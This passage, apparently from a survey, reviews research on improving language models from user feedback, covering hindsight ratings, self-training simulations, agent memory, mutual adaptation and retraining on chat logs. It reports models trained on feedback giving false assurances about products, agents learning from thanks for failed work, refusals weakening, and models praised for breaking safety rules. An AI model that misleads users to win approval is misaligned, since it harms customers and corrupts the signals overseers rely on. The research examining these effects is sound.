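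In a study with 200 people, each participant had an assigned requirement and used a chatbot trained in one of the two ways. Right after the conversation, participants rated the ordinary chatbot 3.74 out of 5 and the hindsight chatbot 3.69. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. The ordinary chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the hindsight chatbot's was 3.71. The average value of participants' decisions was −0.16 with the ordinary chatbot and 0.43 with the hindsight chatbot. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64 percent with the ordinary chatbot and 23 percent with the hindsight chatbot. A company that looked only at the first ratings would have had no reason to prefer the hindsight chatbot, even though it served customers better.

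*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, measured how often a model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted. When the model had no information about the feature, ordinary feedback training raised the rate of false assurances from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. When its information showed that the feature was missing, the rate rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent. The model's internal probabilities suggested that it still distinguished true from false about as well as before, but its claims no longer matched those probabilities.

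In the human study, participants chose from a few fixed questions, read prepared answers and spent no money of their own. Those who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so feedback collected this way would not penalise a chatbot for talking someone out of a good purchase, which is close to what the booking model learned to do.

Hindsight also works best when the outcome is quick and easy to check. A simulator can look up a television's resolution, but it would have to predict months of someone's life to show the effects of bad advice about drinking. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. Their theory also assumes that the user's preferences are fixed, so hindsight corrects false expectations but would not help someone like Bob, whose values the AI had changed.

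## Simulations of long-run learning and mutual adaptation

A training loop that works for a few rounds can still fail over months, because each version of the model produces the attempts that train the next one. Kongsilp (2026) simulated this in *Learning through Discernment*, using language models small enough to run on a phone (0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters). Each night, a model trained on its own work from that day. Training left the original weights fixed and changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The study covers 127 runs, six of which lasted a year.

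### The daily cycle

Most of the runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop, in a version with 1,000 products. The cycle had four steps:

1. The model attempts 30 shopping requests, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt in words.
2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
3. At night, training makes the actions in those lessons more likely. It also replays recent lessons.
4. The next morning, the model takes an exam on 50 requests that never appear in training. The score, from 0 to 100, reflects how well its purchases match the requests.

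Kongsilp compared five judges:

| Judge | What it relies on | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The benchmark's own score for the purchase | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The kind of reaction the simulated user chose, read without error | 42 |
| Self-judging | The model's review of its own steps and purchase | 27 |
| Self-judging with feedback | The same review, plus the user's words | 23 |
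| Feedback reader | A separate model's reading of the user's reaction | 40 (first version, in a second experiment) |

A model that never learned scored 14. The true outcome serves as an upper limit, since no real product has such a judge.

Nearly all of the improvement came from learning to finish a purchase. Before training, the models bought something in 19 percent of exam tasks and usually hit the 15-step limit. Models judged by the true outcome bought something in 99 percent of tasks by day 14, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. In runs that "collapsed", the model stopped buying. The results may therefore not carry over to subtler skills.

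### Improvement followed by decay

Self-judging worked well at first. By day 7, self-judging models averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them, compared with 62 for models trained on the true outcome. Scores then fell in every self-judging run during the second week.

In the year-long experiment, five self-judging models that also received user feedback peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, then declined to an average of 5 by the end of the year, with three at 0. The one model trained on the true outcome for a year ended at 61. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, but scores declined with all four.

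The self-judging models accepted many of their own failures, which made up 17 to 47 percent of their lessons. These failures are a plausible but unproven cause of the decay. Among the self-judging runs, the share of failures only weakly separated good runs from bad ones. The self-judging models also retried tasks they judged badly done and trained on comparisons between the two tries. The models trained on the true outcome did neither, so the two groups differed in more than the judge.

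A correct judge doesn't guarantee lasting improvement either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, using automatic tests as the judge. In one long run, the share of correct programs rose from 25 to 81 percent within 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several random seeds showed the same rise and fall, and penalties for moving too far from earlier weights did not prevent it. Lin used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, whereas Kongsilp's outcome-judged models imitated their successful attempts and kept their scores. The training method seems to matter as well as the judge.

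### Polite reactions to failure

The feedback reader is a separate language model whose weights never change during a run, so it cannot decay along with the model it judges. It receives the user's request, words and next move (leaving, for example, or repeating the request), but no information about the purchase. It scores the reaction 100 for exactly right, 80 for acceptable, 20 for one missed detail and 0 for wrong, and gives no score if the reaction is unclear. Attempts that score 80 or 100 become lessons. Kongsilp built three versions:

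| Version | What it learned from | Simulated user | Exam scores on day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40,000 replies from real chats, with satisfaction labels, plus some silent or vague ones | Reacts plainly to the outcome | 34 to 59 in four runs, 6 in one |
| 2 | 47,800 reactions of many kinds, with a larger model's labels | Sometimes polite, vague or silent | 55 and 57 in two runs, 0 to 3 in three |
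| 3 | 44,746 reactions, for which the larger model answered two questions | Same as for version 2 | 53 to 60 in four runs, 0 in one |

With version 2, three of the five runs collapsed after the first night. In each, the reader had wrongly scored one to three polite goodbyes as successes. In one case, a shopper asked for loafers, and the model bought nothing. The shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader scored this reaction 100 with 92 percent confidence, so the model trained on the failed attempt.

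Long failures also carried extra weight because training counted each step of an attempt separately. An attempt that ran to the 15-step limit counted as much as five three-step purchases. Kongsilp then weighted every lesson equally and waited for five new lessons before training, but two of five runs still collapsed.

Version 3 scores a reaction only if it first classifies the reaction as a clear verdict on the result. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it misclassified 1.0 percent of polite goodbyes and complaints as success, compared with 15.8 percent for version 2. But it recognised fewer genuine acceptances, 59 percent instead of 70. The comparison somewhat favours version 3, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the collapses and its labelling guide contains an example almost identical to the loafers shopper's goodbye.

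One of the five runs with version 3 still collapsed after a single polite goodbye on the first night. Its model then had no successes to learn from, so training kept repeating the same bad lesson and the score stayed at 0 for all 60 days. The other four runs did well for two weeks and then declined, scoring between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, by which point they were doing no better than the self-judging models.

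Bad lessons do not explain this decline, since only 2 to 10 percent of those four models' lessons were failures. The models received only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the models trained on the true outcome, because few users gave a clear yes. This scarcity could explain the decline, but models with version 1 had kept their gains for two weeks on no more than seven lessons in total. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and proposes testing the effect of scarcity directly by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

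### When the user cannot see the result

The WebShop user always knew what the model had bought. Kongsilp therefore also used τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which an agent changes bookings, orders or phone plans. Success depends on the final state of a database that the simulated customer cannot see. Each model served 30 customers a day for 30 days, with three runs per condition.

With version 3 of the feedback reader, 80 percent of the lessons came from failures for which customers had thanked the agent. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights and called the result perfect, although the agent hadn't completed the task. The reader interpreted this reaction correctly, but the customer didn't know the task was incomplete, so even a better reader couldn't have detected the failure from the reaction.

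In airline tasks, customer approval was a sign of failure. In conversations recorded before any training, the reader found approval after 30 percent of failed tasks but only 6 percent of successful ones, perhaps because some requests should be refused.

The larger model's success rate on the exam fell from 23 to 4 percent with the feedback reader and from 23 to 13 percent with the true outcome. With only three runs per condition, the gap between 4 and 13 percent could be due to chance. The difference was clearest in airline tasks, where the final rates were 2 percent with the reader and 35 percent with the true outcome. The smaller model ended slightly higher with the reader (15 percent) than with the true outcome (13 percent). Kongsilp ran no untrained model for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that thanks can be a poor guide to success, but it is less clear how much damage the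 resulting lessons did.

The decline under the true outcome may have come from an unbalanced set of lessons. About three quarters of them concerned airlines, where small models succeed more often. The larger model's airline score rose from 28 to 35 percent, while its score on phone plans, which the lessons did not cover, fell from 32 to 10 percent. Training on successes may strengthen what a model already does well at the expense of other tasks.

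A similar gap between satisfaction and quality appears in *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test of AI agents in finance. Its simulated user was satisfied in a median of 34 percent of practice sessions, long before the agent's work passed a set of hidden checks. For such cases, Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking. This feedback resembles the hindsight feedback Liang and colleagues tested but takes longer to arrive.

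Sincere feedback can also have side effects unrelated to its content. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that repeatedly training a model on its own answers weakened its refusals of harmful requests, even though a friendly simulated user had praised those refusals.

### Failed lessons and final performance

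Kongsilp pooled 97 WebShop runs to see what correlated with exam scores on day 14. The share of failures among a model's lessons had a Spearman correlation of −0.81 with its score, so models with a higher share of failures tended to score lower. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings, and is −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The figure overstates how much failed lessons matter because it includes 25 models trained on the true outcome, which had no failed lessons and all scored between 60 and 63. Without these models, the correlation is −0.61. Failed lessons contribute to collapse, but collapse also raises the share of failed lessons, because a model that has stopped buying can produce only failures, and some of these become lessons.

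The comparison is cleaner for the first night, because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 WebShop runs with a feedback reader, seven included a failed attempt in the first night's lessons, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. None of the other 13 ended that low, although one model that never received any lessons ended at 6. The bad lessons were not assigned at random, but it is hard to see what else would produce so sharp a split.

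It is unclear how often this would happen with real users. In the later WebShop experiments, Kongsilp set the probability of each user reaction by hand. For example, the simulated user gave up half the time when the model bought nothing, before adjustments for personality. Real shoppers may be more or less polite. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated users and found that they influence a conversation differently. The model was more sycophantic than the user when talking with real people, but less sycophantic than the user when talking with simulated ones.

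### Learning in memory instead of weights

Lessons stored in a model's weights are hard to find and remove. The alternative is to store them as text, which in the notation used for the coding assistant changes $m$ and leaves the weights $\theta$ fixed. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested this in *Learning on the Job* with Mistral Large, which companies can run on their own computers, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

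The agents handled 97 banking tasks from τ-bench, the benchmark that τ²-bench extends. They could search about 700 policy documents, and each task came up four times with the same simulated customer, whose wording varied. Tablan and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No memory.** The agent can search the policies but keeps nothing from one attempt to the next.
- **Verdict.** After each attempt, the agent learns only whether it succeeded. It writes a rule after a success and a warning about what to avoid after a failure.
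- **Correction.** After a failed attempt, the agent also receives the correct sequence of actions and writes a rule from it.

Each rule has the form "WHEN the customer's situation is this, THEN do that". The agent writes rules only after a conversation ends, so a confident mistake made during the conversation cannot enter the memory. In later conversations, the agent decides when to search its memory.

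| Model | Condition | Success rate over all attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | No memory | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Correction | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No memory | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Correction | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

The gains grew with repeated attempts. With corrections, Mistral Large went from solving 9 tasks on the first attempt to 23 on the fourth, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48.

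Tablan and colleagues also measured how often success on one attempt was followed by success on the next. For Mistral Large, the rate was 88 percent with verdicts and 65 percent with corrections. Without memory it was 61 percent, since some tasks are easier than others. Corrections therefore did more to help that model solve new tasks than to help it solve them reliably.

The models could also use each other's rules. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9 percent of attempts with the memory Claude Sonnet 5 had built, and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in 31.4 percent with Mistral Large's.

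The study is good evidence that agents can learn to handle recurring situations, but not that they become better at banking in general. Tablan and colleagues argue that the memory does more than store answers, because an agent still has to recognise when a rule applies, and because rules that help a different model cannot be mere quirks of the one that wrote them. Both points are fair, but the agents with corrections wrote their rules from the correct solutions to the same 97 tasks, so the test of transfer to another model used no new problems. During the first round, the memory was already filling with lessons from earlier tasks, yet the agents did about as well as those without memory, which suggests that lessons from one task did little for the others.

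The feedback was also free of errors because it came from the benchmark's check of the database, so it corresponds to Kongsilp's true outcome and not to a customer's thanks. The three researchers ran each condition once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

Memory can also preserve mistakes. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), errors in stored records spread to later tasks. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tests agents with simulated users who reward risky shortcuts and complain when safe behaviour inconveniences them. A subtler problem can occur when an agent draws general rules from its own experience. Suppose it wrongly concludes that the first search result is usually the best, and acts on that rule. The records of those attempts remain even if the rule is deleted, and the agent may draw new rules from them that contain the same error.

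Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They compared ways of using memory over ten rounds, with three models and three sets of tasks, including WebShop. Agents succeeded in 49.0 percent of new tasks when they stored the rules they had inferred, and in 53.5 percent when they stored only raw records of past attempts. They did best, at 59.9 percent, when they kept the raw records, wrote new advice for each task when it seemed useful, and discarded it afterwards. In a more direct test, agents that stored their advice did worse than agents that discarded it in all four comparisons, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

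Agents with stored rules still did better than a standard agent without memory, which averaged about 41 percent across the same settings, so the result does not contradict that of Tablan and colleagues. The rules also came from different sources, and rules that an agent infers from its own attempts may lack the outside check behind an expert's correction. Wang and colleagues found that earlier and later faulty rules were associated, which fits their explanation but does not prove that the earlier rules caused the later ones.

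Rules can also go out of date when the user's preferences change. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) tested agents that ask about preferences before acting. Once an agent had stored confident notes, it stopped asking and kept using them even after the user's preferences had changed. In the terms of the assistance game, it was too confident to expect a question to be worthwhile. Corrections after the action solved the problem because they didn't depend on the agent having doubts.

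### Two agents that adapt to each other

In all these simulations only the AI learns, while the user's way of reacting stays the same or changes on a schedule. Li and Song (2025), in *Co-Alignment*, let both sides learn. Their method, Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), has five parts, all of them neural networks:

- an AI that chooses movements
- a stand-in for the human, which chooses messages and actions
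- a protocol generator, which develops the code for the AI's messages
- a mapper, which translates the human network's internal representation of the situation into the AI's
- an instructor, which sometimes gives the human network guidance

The main test takes place on an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles. The AI has to reach a goal but sees only the 3 × 3 area around itself, while the human network sees the whole map. They exchange short messages, such as a compass direction or a number. Reaching the goal earns 50 points. Each step loses 1 point, each collision loses 5, and messages also carry a small penalty. Episodes last at most 80 steps.

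Training minimises a loss that limits how far each side may drift:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_A\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^A \,\|\, \pi^A_0) - \tau_A\big]_+ + \lambda_H\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^H \,\|\, \pi^H_0) - \tau_H\big]_+ + \cdots$$

Here $\pi^A$ and $\pi^H$ are the current behaviour of the AI and the human network, $\pi^A_0$ and $\pi^H_0$ are their starting behaviour, and $\tau_A$ and $\tau_H$ are their budgets for change. The notation $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The omitted terms discourage complicated messages, mismatched representations and frequent guidance.

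Ordinary RLHF penalizes any KL divergence from the starting model, whereas BiCA penalizes only divergence above a budget. With a budget of 0.2, for example, a network whose KL divergence had reached 0.37 would be penalized only for the excess 0.17. The weights $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_H$ rise automatically while a network is over its budget and fall while it is under.

BiCA reached the goal in 85.5 percent of episodes, compared with 70.3 percent for a baseline in which only the AI adapted. It also took fewer steps on average, 53.8 instead of 59.7. Li and Song conclude that mutual adaptation works better than one-sided adaptation.

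The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because the baseline lacks the protocol generator, the mapper and the instructor, as well as learning on the human side. Any of these three components could account for some or all of the 15 points. For example, a better message code might help just as much even if the human network never changed. To isolate mutual adaptation, an experimenter would have to keep all the components and freeze only the human network.

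Li and Song also report a "mutual adaptation rate" of 89.6 percent for BiCA and 27.2 percent for the baseline. But the baseline's human network could not adapt, so a low score was almost guaranteed.

The paper's appendix also reports results for 15 variants of BiCA, each with one setting or component changed. These variants reportedly ran in the same environment as the main experiment but reached the goal in only 3 to 16 percent of episodes, compared with 85.5 percent for the main result. Some of the changes were minor, such as a larger network, and the paper doesn't explain why they would lower success so much. The appendix also gives 500 episodes per variant, but all the success rates are multiples of 1/32, which would fit 32 episodes and not 500. Until someone explains the gap, the main result needs independent replication.

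Even a clean result would only show how two networks adapt to each other. The network standing in for the user has some human-like features, such as occasional errors in its messages and a 10 percent chance of revising its habits after a message from the AI. But the training procedure can adjust that network's weights directly and measure exactly how far it has drifted, which is impossible with a person. A real system could at most limit its own attempts to influence the user, and would need another way to tell how much the user had changed. Li and Song acknowledge that they used no human participants and studied only short interactions, so learning how real people adapt to a model would require experiments on people.

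The same difficulty affects work with physical robots. Nwankwo, Ellensohn and colleagues (2025), in *SIL*, describe a robot that keeps one representation of its own understanding of a task and another of the human's, and asks for clarification when they diverge. They report an alignment score of about 0.83 between the two. But the robot infers the human's understanding, so the score could be high even if that inference is wrong.

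BiCA's two networks also share a goal that neither can change, and agreement between them on the grid has no value unless the AI reaches it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) presents a mathematical model with no such goal. In each round, a generative model produces several candidates and a user picks one, usually one that suits their current preferences. The model then retrains on the picks, while the user's preferences drift towards what the updated model produces. If the two grow closer, the model may have learned the user's preferences, or those preferences may have shifted towards the model's output.

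## Retraining on recorded conversations

Developers can retrain a model on the many existing logs of real conversations. These logs contain feedback from real people, whereas simulated users react however the experimenter has arranged. Few of the messages contain a rating or even praise, but many contain a follow-up such as "I said YES or NO only", from which a developer can infer what was wrong with the previous answer. However, the people who gave this feedback never interact with the retrained model.

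### How a follow-up message becomes an update

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on follow-ups without a rating, a reward model or a rewritten answer. They rely on an ability that chatbots already have, which is correcting an answer after a complaint. Their method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), works as follows:

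1. Take the conversation so far $x$, the assistant's answer $y$ and the user's next message $o$.
2. Compute the probability that the model gives each token of $y$ (a word or part of a word) when its input is $x$ alone.
3. Add $o$ to the input, labelled as a future user message that should guide the answer, and compute the probabilities of the same tokens again.
4. Train the model, without $o$ in its input, to make tokens more likely if their probability rose and less likely if it fell.

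The model writes nothing new. It only rescores the old answer. If $p_i$ is the probability of the answer's $i$-th token in step 2 and $p_i'$ is its probability in step 3, the update for that token depends on the log ratio

$$A_i = \log \frac{p_i'}{p_i}$$

Both probabilities take the earlier part of the answer as given.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet, demands a YES or NO answer, and objects when the model replies "YES, water is wet." Suppose the model first gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.20, but gives it 0.05 with the objection in the input. The comma's log ratio is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.39, so training discourages it. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.60 to 0.90, its log ratio is about +0.41, so training encourages it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

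An irrelevant follow-up should barely change token probabilities. If a user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4, a token with a probability of 0.20 should stay near 0.20, which gives a log ratio near zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues saw this in their examples, though a change of subject occasionally produced weakly positive values, as if it were mild approval. That interpretation is reasonable if the user is satisfied, but users can also change the subject because they have given up.

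Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that the average log ratio for a whole answer equals the user's hidden reward for it, minus a normalising term. The proof assumes that users choose their messages according to that reward and that the model responds to them like an ideal Bayesian. They call these assumptions idealised. The polite customers in Kongsilp's simulations, who thanked an agent for failed work, would violate them.

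### WildChat and WildFeedback

The main source of logs is WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT from people who got free access in exchange for sharing them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages. About 27 percent retried a request with some feedback, 5 percent retried without any, and 1 percent expressed praise. The rest were opening requests or new ones. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback made up 83 percent of messages.

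*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extracted a smaller dataset from WildChat. GPT-4 checked 148,715 multi-turn conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and found such signs in about 12.8 percent. Its chance-corrected agreement with human annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, where 1 is perfect. The annotators agreed with one another to a similar degree. Dissatisfaction appeared in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, and Shi and colleagues warn that the dataset therefore underrepresents satisfied users.

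Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on the 14,000 WildFeedback conversations that included a follow-up, which gave them about 50,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data was off-policy. The table shows scores before and after training.

| Model and training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, maths and coding | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
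|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WildFeedback | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, WildFeedback | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT, WildFeedback | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, WildFeedback | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
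| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare answers with those of a reference model. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

Most of the gains are small. Qwen3-8B's rise on IFEval amounts to passing about six more of the 541 prompts, and Kleine Buening and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs. The main exception is Qwen3-4B, which had the largest gain of all, on AlpacaEval, even though they suggest that smaller models use follow-ups less reliably.

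Ordinary fine-tuning on the recorded answers cut Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, which rules out simple imitation of those answers as the explanation for the gains. The experiments did not include a run with the follow-ups shuffled between conversations, which would show how much of the gain depends on what users wrote. The nearest substitute is the comparison with random WildChat conversations. Training on the random conversations produced smaller gains, as expected if the feedback matters, but the two sets of conversations may also differ in other ways.

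### Personalisation with simulated users

The same paper reports much larger effects in experiments where language models played the users. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who preferred concise, casual, beginner-friendly text, and its weights were updated as the replies came in. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its summaries to the original model's more than 85 percent of the time, and after 200, more than 95 percent. When the user's preferences were reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In a longer test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another over 1,500 interactions and kept the earlier ones.

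These simulated users were unusually helpful. Their instructions told them to comment only on the preferences in their profile, and the same model that played the user also judged the results. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far simulated feedback can differ from real feedback. It counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated users gave such feedback in 97.0 percent of tasks in one training log, while real users did so in 50.4 percent of tasks in another. Matching the types of task barely narrowed the gap. The personalisation test shows that the update rule can pick up a clear and consistent preference, but it would probably do so more slowly with real users.

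### Meta's rewritten answers

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, instead used WildChat to train Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of better and worse answers. When a user had asked again and given feedback, the model used the feedback to revise the unsatisfactory answer, then learned to prefer the revision to the original. The model also received a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations. For each request without feedback, it wrote 64 answers, and a reward model given the same summary picked the best and worst.

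They also trained a control model on answers rewritten from scratch, without the old answer or the user's feedback. This makes it possible to separate the value of the feedback from the value of simply trying again:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Trained on rewrites from scratch | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Trained on rewrites with feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |

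In the first comparison, a judge model read the user's earlier conversations and estimated which answer that user would prefer. Feedback accounted for 5.7 of the 19.5 points gained. On AlpacaEval, which doesn't measure any particular user's preferences, it accounted for only 0.5 of 14.3. The follow-ups seem to have helped the model mostly with individual users' preferences and rather little with answering users it has no information about.

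Filtering mattered even more. Jin and colleagues report that training on rewrites with feedback gained 23.4 points on the user-based test and 17.7 on standard benchmarks when the rewrites were filtered, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 when they were not. The filter discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, so much of the improvement depended on the reward model as well as the feedback. Average accuracy also rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent in an experiment on reasoning, but its users were simulated.

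### The dispute over noisy feedback

Liu, Zhang and Choi reached a less encouraging conclusion in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They studied two sets of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. The LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, where people go to test chatbots. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch. For LMSYS, a reward model scored the version written with the complaint higher only 48 percent of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19 percent when it was not.

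They then trained two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the rewrites. The results for WildChat depended on the test:

| Model and test | Rewrites from scratch | Rewrites with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | 51.66 | 31.80 |

MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, while WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which can hurt its performance when users have already said exactly what they want.

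Praise was no safer to train on. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and inspection showed that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules. A developer who reinforced all praised answers would therefore reinforce some in which the model broke those rules.

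Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful but automatic judges fail to detect its value. They planted errors in good answers, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3 percent of the errors without feedback and 95.6 percent with it. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised Gemini's rate from 70 to 89 percent and the much smaller Qwen3-8B's from 26 to 53 percent.

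A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the revisions without reading the feedback. Even when Gemini 3 Flash had needed feedback to fix a planted error, the judge preferred the corrected answer just 54.6 percent of the time. It tended to reward changes of style and overlook the error. Shi and colleagues had noticed a similar problem with GPT-4, which often favoured answers that ignored a user's stated preferences unless it was given those preferences as a checklist.

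This explains the 19 percent result, where the reward model could not read the complaint, better than the 48 percent result, where it could. It also doesn't explain why scores rose on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench, since a language model judged both. The evidence from real conversations is also weaker. There, "fixed" means that the revision did what the user asked, which is easier for a model that has read the request. Human checks agreed with these verdicts only slightly better than chance (0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors). Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no model, so their work doesn't show whether the benefit would survive retraining.

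A more basic reason for the conflicting results may be that feedback from one user doesn't always apply to others. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The complaint helps with that recipe, but a model would get worse if it learned from it to answer every pasta request with a vegan dish. Their automatic check classified only 47.9 percent of the complaints as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question.

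Li and colleagues divided feedback more finely. In a sample of real conversations, Qwen3-8B classed 19 percent of the pieces of feedback as corrections that any valid answer needed, 43 percent as optional refinements, and 38 percent as nothing usable. Their system trains one adapter on the corrections and another to decide when a refinement is appropriate. On MemoryBench, a test with simulated feedback, sending both kinds through one adapter lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 53.22 to 51.05. On the same test, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49.17 to 49.56 but lowered the larger model's from 49.81 to 48.69. SDPO therefore showed no consistent gain in this outside test, although Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

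The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they used different data, training methods and tests. Liu and colleagues included people who were testing chatbots, kept every revision prompted by a complaint, and trained weak models to imitate them in full. Jin and colleagues selected users with long histories and filtered the revisions heavily. Kleine Buening and colleagues mostly used conversations that Shi and colleagues had already selected for feedback, and adjusted more capable models token by token. None of these studies ran WildBench on a model trained with SDPO. *WildReward* (2026) reports that reward models trained on real conversations can match or beat conventional ones, so the logs contain usable information, but it is hard to decide which parts of it should change a model for everyone.

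### Users who never meet the retrained model

Benchmark gains from retraining on old logs can show that what people wrote to one model helps another give answers to new prompts that a judge rates as better, but not how people would respond to those answers. WildChat users were complaining about GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. A retrained Qwen3-8B makes different mistakes, which would draw different complaints, and a user who trusted it more might stop checking its answers and complain less. Jin and colleagues expect people to give more feedback once they know that a model learns from it. A benchmark with fixed prompts would not measure any of these changes.

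A single round of training on fixed logs also gives a model no chance to discover the feedback gaming that Williams and colleagues observed, because the model cannot flatter or mislead someone whose reply is already on record. That chance arises when the retrained model's answers prompt the next batch of messages, as they do when a company trains on live traffic. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could then steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, because SDPO does not distinguish between benign and hostile follow-ups. Unsafe behaviour may not require hostile users, since refusals also weakened under the friendly feedback that Abdel Sadek and colleagues simulated.

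Among these studies, a small test by Jin and colleagues comes closest to measuring human reactions. Ten people each compared answers at 50 points in recorded conversations, and they preferred the retrained models to the original Llama 72.6 and 74.0 percent of the time. But they were judging replies to other people's requests, so a bad answer couldn't disrupt a task of their own.

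## User studies of steering and evaluating a model

When people use a model for a task of their own, its replies can change what they ask for next. Interactive alignment depends on how well they can tell the model what they want and how reliably they can judge its output. Researchers have studied both, but often with simulated users when real ones would have been more informative.

### Rewarding a reply for what happens next

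Ordinary RLHF scores each reply on its own. A clarifying question tends to lose to a complete-looking answer, because the benefit of the question comes later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model with a reward that takes later turns into account. For a reply $y_t$, it is

$$\mathrm{MR}(y_t \mid h_t, g) = \mathbb{E}_f\big[\,S - \min(\lambda n, 1) + J\,\big]$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $g$ is the user's goal and $f$ is a possible continuation. $S$ measures how well the final result matches a reference solution. The middle term penalizes length, where $n$ counts the tokens the user has to read and write. $J$ is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation is. To estimate the average, the model continues the conversation with a simulated user several times, for a few turns each.

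In one example, the simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model immediately writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The user objects, but the final version is still wrong. CollabLLM first asks which splitting tool to use and how to handle errors, then writes code that passes every test.

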